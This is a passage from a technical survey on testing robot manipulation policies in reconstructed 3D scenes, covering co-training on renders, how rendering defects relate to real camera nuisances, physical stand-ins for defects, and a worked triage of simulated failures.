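Jain and colleagues adapt the policy to the renders with brief extra training, called co-training. People operate a simulated robot with a virtual-reality controller to record about 350 demonstrations in 15 reconstructed scenes. The policy then trains on batches of 128 examples, 90 percent from the original real data and 10 percent from the simulated demonstrations, so 1,000 steps use about 13,000 simulated examples. Even a few hundred steps greatly improve the correlation between simulated and real scores.

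The demonstrations don't need to come from the scene or task under test. Jain and colleagues compared three mixtures of simulated data:

- only the 15 other scenes
- those scenes plus different tasks in the target scenes
- those scenes plus the target tasks themselves

All three gave similar correlations. Adding different tasks in the target scenes worked slightly better than adding the target tasks, possibly because the policies quickly overfitted to the target tasks. The extra training seems mainly to adapt the policy to how the renders look, so a team can do it once and then test in new scenes.

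Jain and colleagues trained every policy for 10,000 steps in five separate runs. The correlation between simulated and real performance was reliably high after 1,000 steps but fell when training went on too long, which they attribute to overfitting. A likely mechanism is that every policy eventually gets good at the simulated demonstrations, which erases the differences the test should measure.

This method suits small errors that affect every frame, such as slightly wrong lighting. It may not help with a large hole that appears in one camera pose, since the 350 demonstrations may not contain anything like it. Nobody appears to have repeated Nishizawa and colleagues' damage experiments with policies trained this way.

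### Fine-tuning detectors on renders

In driving research, Lindström and colleagues measured how such training affects performance on both real images and renders. They fine-tuned their detectors in three ways. The simplest distorts real images with noise, blur, colour changes and lower resolution. The second replaces some real images with renders of the same views. The third uses a network to make real photographs look like renders, which takes far fewer resources than reconstructing more scenes.

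Simple distortions did little for FCOS3D, whose score on renders stayed at 13.5 mAP. The table shows the results for the other two methods.

| Detector | Images added in fine-tuning | mAP on real images | mAP on renders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | None | 32.2 | 13.5 | 18.7 |
| FCOS3D | Renders | 31.2 | 23.5 | 7.7 |
| FCOS3D | Photographs made to look like renders | 32.5 | 24.5 | 8.0 |
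| PETR | None | 38.6 | 20.2 | 18.4 |
| PETR | Renders | 35.1 | 29.3 | 5.8 |
| PETR | Photographs made to look like renders | 31.4 | 26.1 | 5.3 |
| BEVFormer | None | 38.4 | 29.1 | 9.3 |
| BEVFormer | Renders | 38.5 | 31.7 | 6.8 |
| BEVFormer | Photographs made to look like renders | 37.5 | 33.0 | 4.5 |

FCOS3D gained 10 points on renders and lost 1 on real images. PETR's smallest difference, 5.3 points, is partly misleading, because fine-tuning also lowered its score on real images by 7.2 points. Every detector still showed a difference of several points, even on these easy views close to the photographs.

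Training on renders can also improve a model's performance on real images. When Lindström and colleagues trained the mapping model MapTRv2 on renders from turned cars, its real-image score rose from 26.6 to 27.5 mAP on one set of locations.

### Randomising the Gaussians

A reconstructed scene also lets researchers vary the training images in 3D. In *ViserDex*, Bhardwaj, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to turn objects using a single camera. A neural network estimates the object's position and orientation from the image. To train this network, they changed the colours of the object's Gaussians before rendering it. Some changes affect single Gaussians at random, and others affect neighbouring patches, parts of similar colour, or the whole object. Patches imitate shadows and marks, and whole-object changes imitate different exposure or room light.

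On real images, the network's estimate was within 10 millimetres and 10 degrees in 65 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for a network trained on unchanged splats. Under dim, coloured, moving light, the figures were 56 and 37 percent. Changes to the whole object mattered most, and without them accuracy under that lighting fell to 24 percent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues varied only the colour of single objects, so their results don't show whether a policy can learn to ignore holes and floaters. Wang, Yeung and colleagues went further by changing the table texture, lighting and shape of the background Gaussians and adding distracting objects. In simulation, a policy trained without these changes succeeded in 97 of 100 trials in the normal scene but only 46 with new visual changes. A policy trained with such changes succeeded in 92 and 90, respectively. The paper's text gives the drop in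 the normal scene as 2 percent, but its table shows a drop of 5 points, which could be due to chance.

### Is it still the same policy?

The main objection to all this training is that the team ends up testing a policy it won't deploy. Let π be the original policy, π′ the adapted one, and *F* a failure rate. The team measures π′ in simulation but needs to know about π on the robot. The error splits into two parts:

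*F*(π′, simulated) − *F*(π, real) = [*F*(π′, simulated) − *F*(π′, real)] + [*F*(π′, real) − *F*(π, real)]

The first bracket is the adapted policy's real-to-sim gap, which co-training is meant to shrink. The second is how much the training changes the policy's real behaviour, which a simulated test can't measure. PETR's results are scores rather than failure rates. Training it on photographs made to look like renders left a real-to-sim gap of 5.3 points but changed its real score by 7.2 points.

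The training can also hide a real weakness. In the experiment by Wang, Yeung and colleagues, a search over table textures and lights would find many failures in the ordinary policy and few in the one trained on visual changes. A real camera could record many of those changes. A team that searched with the adapted policy but deployed the ordinary one would miss a weakness that more than halved the deployed policy's success rate. Training on black holes might similarly hide a policy's reaction to a camera that briefly goes dark.

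The simplest reply is to deploy the adapted policy, as Bhardwaj and colleagues and Wang, Yeung and colleagues do. In their work, the extra training is supposed to make the robot more robust. A team that does this then has to check that the training hasn't made the policy worse in reality, as it did for PETR.

If the original policy has to stay in use, some evidence suggests that an adapted copy can stand in for it when the goal is to rank policies. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between their adapted policies' scores and those from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots at many sites. RoboArena published its scores separately, so they presumably come from versions without the simulated training. But a correlation between average scores doesn't show that the original and adapted policies fail in the same situations. The correlation also fell when the policies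 were trained too much, which supports this objection.

Adaptation isn't always necessary, since Zhang and colleagues got high correlations without any simulated training data. But each of their policies handled one task in one workspace, whereas Jain and colleagues tested general-purpose VLAs in unfamiliar rooms.

Without using the robot, a team can also measure how much the training changed the policy by running π and π′ on the same recorded real images and computing the action discrepancy Δ between them, especially around grasps. If Δ is large, results for π′ are weak evidence about π. A small Δ is reassuring only for the kinds of images in the recordings.

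The team can then rerun the scenarios from the search with the original and adapted policies. If only the original fails, either the renderer caused the failure or the training fixed a real weakness. Repairing the image and rerunning the original policy can help determine which.

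## Which failures on flawed images still deserve a trial on the robot?

A failure on a flawed image deserves a robot trial if a real camera where the robot will work could produce an image that disrupts the policy in the same way. A repair test can't show whether one could, because it runs entirely in simulation.

### Defects with real look-alikes

Many rendering defects resemble ordinary nuisances, though none matches exactly.

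| Defect in the render | Real nuisance it resembles | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Floater near the wrist camera | Smear on the lens | The smear stays in one part of the image and is blurred, while the floater slides across the image as the arm moves |
| Wrong colour cast | Lamp of a different colour | A new lamp usually moves the shadows and highlights too |
| Texture seam across the table | Edge of a tablecloth | The cloth has a thickness and casts a thin shadow |
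| Black hole in the ceiling | Dark warehouse roof | A real roof has beams, lamps and some reflected light |
| Cup without a shadow | Cup under soft, even light | Soft light weakens every shadow in the room, not just the cup's |

How an image looks to an engineer is a poor guide here, because the policy may react strongly to a difference that people hardly notice. It makes more sense to compare effects. Let μ(*x*) be the policy's average action chunk on image *x*, *I* the flawed render and *I*₀ the repaired one. The defect shifts the policy's actions by

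*v* = μ(*I*) − μ(*I*₀)

A real photograph *r* with the nuisance and a photograph *r*₀ without it, both from the same camera pose, give the corresponding shift:

*w* = μ(*r*) − μ(*r*₀)

The defect is physically realisable if someone can produce a nuisance whose *w* has about the same direction and size as *v*. If a floater moves the hand's target 30 millimetres to the left, a lens smear that moves it 25 millimetres to the left is a good match, but one that moves it 3 millimetres is not. Nobody appears to have tested this criterion on a robot, and it has the same limits as any comparison on single frames.

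The nuisance must also be plausible in the robot's workplace. Pointing a laser at the camera is physically possible anywhere, but a team has little reason to test for it if the robot works in a locked laboratory.

### The case for discarding impossible images

Robot time is scarce, and a policy can fail on an unlimited number of images that it will never receive. An engineer can't reproduce these failures on hardware or confirm that a fix worked. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier attacks that optimised the colours of a patch because the resulting patches are physically implausible. They instead use ordinary pictures that anyone could print.

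It is hard to decide what a real camera could record. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, studied six ways to attack a robot's camera. An attacker can blind it with a laser, project a picture, or add coloured stripes to the image with a flickering laser. Electromagnetic interference can turn bands of the image purple, or cut out part of a frame and stitch the rest together. Ultrasound can trick an image stabiliser into blurring a still scene. An engineer who found purple bands or a repeated strip of tabletop in a render would probably blame the renderer, but a real camera can produce both under electromagnetic interference.

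Lu and colleagues first imitated these effects in LIBERO by editing the images at three strengths, then reproduced them with lasers, a projector and other equipment on a real Franka arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. All six disturbances can therefore occur in the real world, though most need an attacker. The table shows success rates for two of the four VLAs. The simulated figures are averages over four groups of tasks at the strongest setting, and the real ones come from ten attempts at moving a block.

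| Disturbance | π0, simulated | π0, real | π0-fast, simulated | π0-fast, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10/10 | 86% | 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0/10 | 61% | 0/10 |
| Projected picture | 91% | 1/10 | 84% | 0/10 |
| Purple bands | 93% | 6/10 | 84% | 0/10 |
| Cut and stitched frame | 76% | 0/10 | 76% | 0/10 |
| Coloured laser stripes | 76% | 3/10 | 78% | 0/10 |
| Blur | 61% | 1/10 | 68% | 0/10 |

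Lu and colleagues describe the physical and simulated results as strongly aligned. Both show that the disturbances can harm the policies, and the purple bands were the mildest for π0 in both, but the amount of harm differed greatly. A projected picture hardly affected π0 in simulation, but with the picture projected in the real set-up, π0 succeeded in only one of ten trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could be as high as about 45 percent. The tasks differed, the policies had only an hour of demonstrations from the real set-up, and the physical disturbances may have been stronger than the edited ones.

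These results weaken the case for discarding failures on flawed images, because strange-looking images can be real and a disturbance that seems harmless in simulation can be severe on the robot. It still makes sense to discard failures caused by defects with no plausible real-world counterpart, such as popping between overlapping Gaussians.

### The case for treating the failure as a warning

A failure on an impossible image can still reveal a real weakness if the policy is reacting to something that also appears in possible images, such as an unfamiliar colour. The best evidence comes from *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which forecast a policy's success rate from edited photographs and checked the forecasts on a robot.

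An image editor changed photographs from the robot's cameras according to a written request, such as one for blue lighting or a trash can beside the objects. It made four versions of each, and a vision-language model picked the best one or rejected them all. The researchers then measured how unfamiliar each edited image was to the policy by computing the average distance between the policy's internal representation of the image and the nearest representations from the training data.

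They set a threshold on this distance using ordinary images. The policies succeeded about 65 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, so the threshold marks about 35 percent of ordinary images as anomalous. The forecast success rate for a new condition is the share of its edited images below the threshold. If 70 of 100 blue-lit images are above it, the forecast is 30 percent.

Majumdar and colleagues made forecasts for two policies under twelve conditions: red, green and blue lighting, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. They then physically set up each condition and ran each policy in it at least 20 times, for more than 500 trials in total.

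| Forecast from | Policy | Rank correlation with real results | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images | Hybrid | 0.8 | 10 points |
| Edited images | Plain diffusion | 0.7 | 19 points |
| Real photographs of the conditions | Hybrid | 0.6 | 20 points |
| Real photographs of the conditions | Plain diffusion | 0.8 | 21 points |

The edited images worked about as well as real photographs, although there were five times as many edited ones, which reduces noise. All twelve conditions could be set up physically, but many of the edited images showed scenes that could not exist. The editor changed the colour of the light without changing the shadows, and it edited the overhead and wrist views separately, so a new object could have a different shape in each. A reconstructed room with a moved lamp has a similar lighting error.

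With only twelve conditions, a rank correlation of 0.7 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. The forecasts are also for conditions rather than individual images, and they use only the first frame of each attempt. Image editors are designed to produce realistic images, whereas a black hole or a floater may look unfamiliar to the policy without resembling any condition in the real room. The study therefore supports using a flawed image to choose a condition to test, but it gives no reason to trust the failure rate measured on that image.

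Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, extended the idea to whole rollouts. They edited the first overhead image, then had a video model fill in the other three camera views and generate eight seconds of video in response to the policy's actions. They recreated the edited scenes on a real robot with coloured cloths, plush toys and new objects. For their best policy, the success rates in the generated videos ranked the kinds of change in nearly the right order of difficulty and had a correlation of 0.86 with the real success rates. That correlation is based on only a handful of conditions, and the generated success rates were lower than the real ones.

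The video model also made mistakes, such as showing an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling another one. But some of the failures it predicted were real. In generated video, the policy touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The policy did both again when the researchers staged the scenes with props. These examples were selected, so they don't show how many predicted failures would be false.

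### Lamps and textures that a real room could have

A failure in simulation is a more useful warning when the simulated change could happen in a real room. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs in LIBERO with controlled changes to the scene. The lighting tests vary the light's colour and direction and the strength of highlights, and turn shadows on or off. The background tests cover the walls or table with one of 950 textures, such as brick or fabric. The table shows success rates for four of the models.

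| Model | Cameras | Unchanged | New lighting | New textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fixed only | 76.5% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fixed and wrist | 97.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained without wrist camera | Fixed only | 95.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| π0 | Fixed and wrist | 94.2% | 79.6% | 78.5% |

Almost all of these changes could occur in the real world, except switching off the shadows, because objects under a directional lamp always cast them. A simulated cup that casts no shadow on a splatted table has the same defect. The published scores combine all four lighting changes, so they don't show how much harm the missing shadows did.

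Fei and colleagues argue that the models withstand lighting changes largely because the wrist camera's close-up view changes less. When they blacked out only the fixed camera's image, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts, compared with almost none when both images were black. The wrist camera may not offer this protection in a reconstructed scene, where its view often has the worst defects.

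The supplement to the 2026 version of *LIBERO-Plus* adds a small test in which a real arm picks up cookies. Success fell from 67 percent in the original scene to 27 percent with changed backgrounds and 33 percent with image noise. The rates move in steps of 20 points, which suggests about five trials at each of three severity levels, too few for a precise estimate. The test did not cover lighting. But in the comparison of three simulators and a real robot, changes in appearance did almost no harm on the real robot. Whether texture matters evidently depends on the policy and the task.

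Weaknesses also change quickly as models improve. In *LIBERO-Plus*'s 2025 test, the original OpenVLA had a 15.6 percent success rate across all the changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent for its own policy and 94.1 percent under background changes, with π0.5 close behind overall. Failures found in last year's policy therefore need to be rerun in simulation before anyone tests them on a robot.

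### The case for using the failures as training data

Training a policy to succeed despite a defect seems to avoid the question of whether a real camera could record it. The defect may also be useful because it is strange. In the robot-hand study, randomly colouring individual Gaussians, which produces an appearance no real object has, was among the changes that made position estimates on real images more accurate.

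Zhao and colleagues trained VLAs on successful rollouts from the difficult scenes that Q-DEG had found. They kept only the shortest success for each scene and mixed in some of the original training data to preserve performance on ordinary tasks. In simulation, π0.5's success rate on held-out Q-DEG scenes more than doubled, to 82 percent. On ordinary tasks, its success rate fell by about 3 points, and π0-FAST's fell by about 7.

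Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a real Kinova arm, which had to reach either the bowl in the centre of the table or the one next to a plate. They trained the starting policy on 40 simulated demonstrations per task, ran 832 rollouts to search simulated copies of both tasks, and trained it further on the successful ones. They gave a comparison policy the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. Each policy made 20 attempts per task, and an attempt counted as a success if the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes.

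The policy trained on Q-DEG's scenes reached the target bowl more consistently, while the others often went to the same wrong places. The improvement is plausible, but with only 20 attempts each, even a difference of 16 successes to 10 would not be statistically significant.

Most of the changes Q-DEG makes to objects, cameras, lamps and colours could be reproduced in the real world, but Zhao and colleagues did not recreate any of the scenes on the real robot. Their result shows that training on varied difficult scenes can help, but it does not show that the robot would have failed in those scenes.

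In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched in simulation for deformed objects that a robot would fail to handle, then tested such shapes on a real arm. Success fell from 90 percent to as low as 22.5 percent, and training on the shapes restored it to as much as 90 percent. Shapes are easy to test on a real robot because someone can make the object and put it in front of the robot.

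Other studies support training on disturbances. Guo and colleagues (*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, 2026) trained policies against disturbed inputs and tested them on a real arm under four types of disturbance. Their method beat π0 by 65.6 percentage points with 25 demonstrations and by 30 points with many more. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 rollouts in altered scenes. Its score rose from 78.6 to 89.3 percent under image noise, but only from 92.7 to 94.9 percent under new lighting, where it had little room to improve.

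Majumdar and colleagues improved their hybrid policy by recording about 100 new demonstrations on the real robot under each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. Success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and table that the new demonstrations did not cover. This supports using flawed images to decide which demonstrations to record, since the edited images never entered the training data.

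None of these studies trained a policy on holes or floaters and then tested it on a robot. A policy trained to ignore dark blobs near the gripper may also ignore a dark cable there. Training is a reasonable use for a large set of found failures, but a team that needs to know whether a particular failure is real still has to test it on the robot.

### Cheap physical stand-ins

A stand-in is a simple change to the real room or camera that imitates the defect. Most cost a few euros and take minutes to set up.

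- **Wrong colours or lighting.** Move the lamp or change its bulb. For a uniform colour cast, put a tinted filter over the lens. The team should lock the camera's exposure and white balance first, or the camera will remove part of the tint.
- **Haze or a blurred patch.** Put a clear cover over the lens and smudge it with a fingerprint or a little grease.
- **A floater.** Hang a small piece of foam on a thread in view of the camera but out of the arm's path. A smudge is a worse substitute because it doesn't move in the image.
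- **A seam, stain or blurred tabletop.** Print the rendered table surface at life size on matt paper and lay it on the real table. A flat print can't imitate a bulge.
- **A missing ceiling.** Hold a sheet of black card above the arm, or cover the top of a fisheye lens with tape if the hole stays in about the same part of the image.

Before any rollout, the team can put the arm in the pose where the simulated policy first went wrong and photograph the scene with and without the stand-in. They can then run the policy on both photographs to measure *w*, the shift in its actions, and compare it with the defect's shift *v*.

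The meaning of ten successes in ten trials depends on how much the smudge changed the policy's actions. If it barely changed them, it was too weak an imitation, and the trials provide almost no evidence about the floater. If it shifted them as much as the floater did, the policy probably corrects itself as new images arrive. Even then, ten successes are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. They are good evidence against the 60 percent failure rate that a search might have reported, but weak evidence against a rate of 15 percent.

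If a stand-in for the image defect makes the robot fail, the policy has a real weakness, even if the original defect turns out to cause failures in a different way. The team needs to alternate trials with and without the stand-in, because the policy may also fail that day for unrelated reasons.

### A worked triage of 100 failures

The numbers in this example are invented. A scenario search in a reconstructed room returns 100 scenes in which a policy fails often. The table gives the true causes of these failures, which the team doesn't know.

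| True cause of the simulated failures | Scenes | Would the real robot fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed picture, no harmful real counterpart | 45 | No |
| Flawed picture, harmful real counterpart | 15 | Yes, when it meets the counterpart |
| Genuine weakness, picture not at fault | 20 | Yes |
| Physics error | 10 | No |
| Bad luck in the search's few rollouts | 10 | No |

35 of the 100 failures are real. The team starts with the checks that take the least effort, going roughly from simulation to filming and photographs, then robot trials.

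| Check | Cost | Scenes tested | Scenes removed | Real failures wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with 20 new seeds | 2,000 simulated rollouts | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Vary friction and mass | 1,800 simulated rollouts | 90 | 8 | 1 |
| Repair the picture and rerun | New filming, 1,640 simulated rollouts | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph stand-ins and compare actions | Two photographs per stand-in | 56 | 37 | 4 |
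| Run the robot with stand-ins | 80 robot trials | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| Recreate the other scenes on the robot | 104 robot trials | 26 | 11 | 3 |

The new seeds remove nine scenes that failed only by chance and one real failure where the policy happened to do well on those seeds. Varying friction and mass removes seven physics errors and one real failure that occurs only on slippery objects.

The repair test sorts the 82 remaining scenes without removing any. In 56 of them, the failures largely disappear after the repair, so the picture probably caused those failures, and the scenes go to the stand-in checks. In the other 26, the policy still fails with the repaired picture, and the team can test these scenes directly by placing the objects in the same positions on the real table.

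The 56 picture-related scenes come from eight defects, so the team needs at most eight stand-ins. It can't devise a stand-in for two of the defects, and the stand-ins for two others don't change the policy's actions. Dropping these four defects removes 37 scenes, including four real failures. For 14 of the 37, a better stand-in might have been worth trying.

The remaining 19 scenes involve four defects. For each defect, the team runs ten robot trials with the stand-in and ten without. The robot often fails with the black card and the tinted filter, which confirms ten scenes. It doesn't often fail with the foam or the printed seam, so the team drops the other nine scenes, including two that were real failures.

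The team makes four attempts on the robot at each of the 26 scenes that failed even with a good picture, and counts a scene as confirmed if at least two attempts fail. This rule confirms 82 percent of scenes where the robot's true failure rate is 60 percent, and falsely confirms 5 percent of those where it is 10 percent. It confirms 15 of the 18 real failures and none of the other eight scenes.

The team confirms 25 scenes as failures, 24 of them correctly, and misses 11 real failures. This takes 184 robot trials, or about three and a half hours at the pace *RoboDojo* achieved. Four attempts at each of the original 100 scenes would have taken 400 trials. Most of the flawed images, including those with a harmful counterpart, would have had no visible effect on the robot because the real room has a ceiling.

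If the team had discarded every scene that the repair cured, it would have avoided the 80 stand-in trials but confirmed only 15 real failures instead of 24. The nine extra failures depend on the share of flawed pictures that have a harmful counterpart, which is an invented number here. With 3 such scenes instead of 15, the same 80 trials would confirm about two failures, and discarding would be the better choice. A team can estimate this share by trying stand-ins for its most common defects first.

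A useful failure report lets someone else repeat each step or reopen a rejected case. It should record:

- the policy version, scene settings, seeds and number of simulated failures and attempts, before and after the repair
- the first image on which the policy's actions change, in its flawed and repaired versions, with the camera's distance from the nearest photograph in the scan
- the suspected defect and the real nuisance that most resembles it, or a statement that nobody could think of one
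- the stand-in, its photographs, the camera's exposure and white-balance settings, and the shifts *v* and *w*
- the number of robot trials and failures, with and without the stand-in
- the check that removed the scene, if any, and the reason

"Not confirmed" is a better label than "false" for a rejected scene. The team can use the recorded stand-in to test the scene again if the robot moves to another building.
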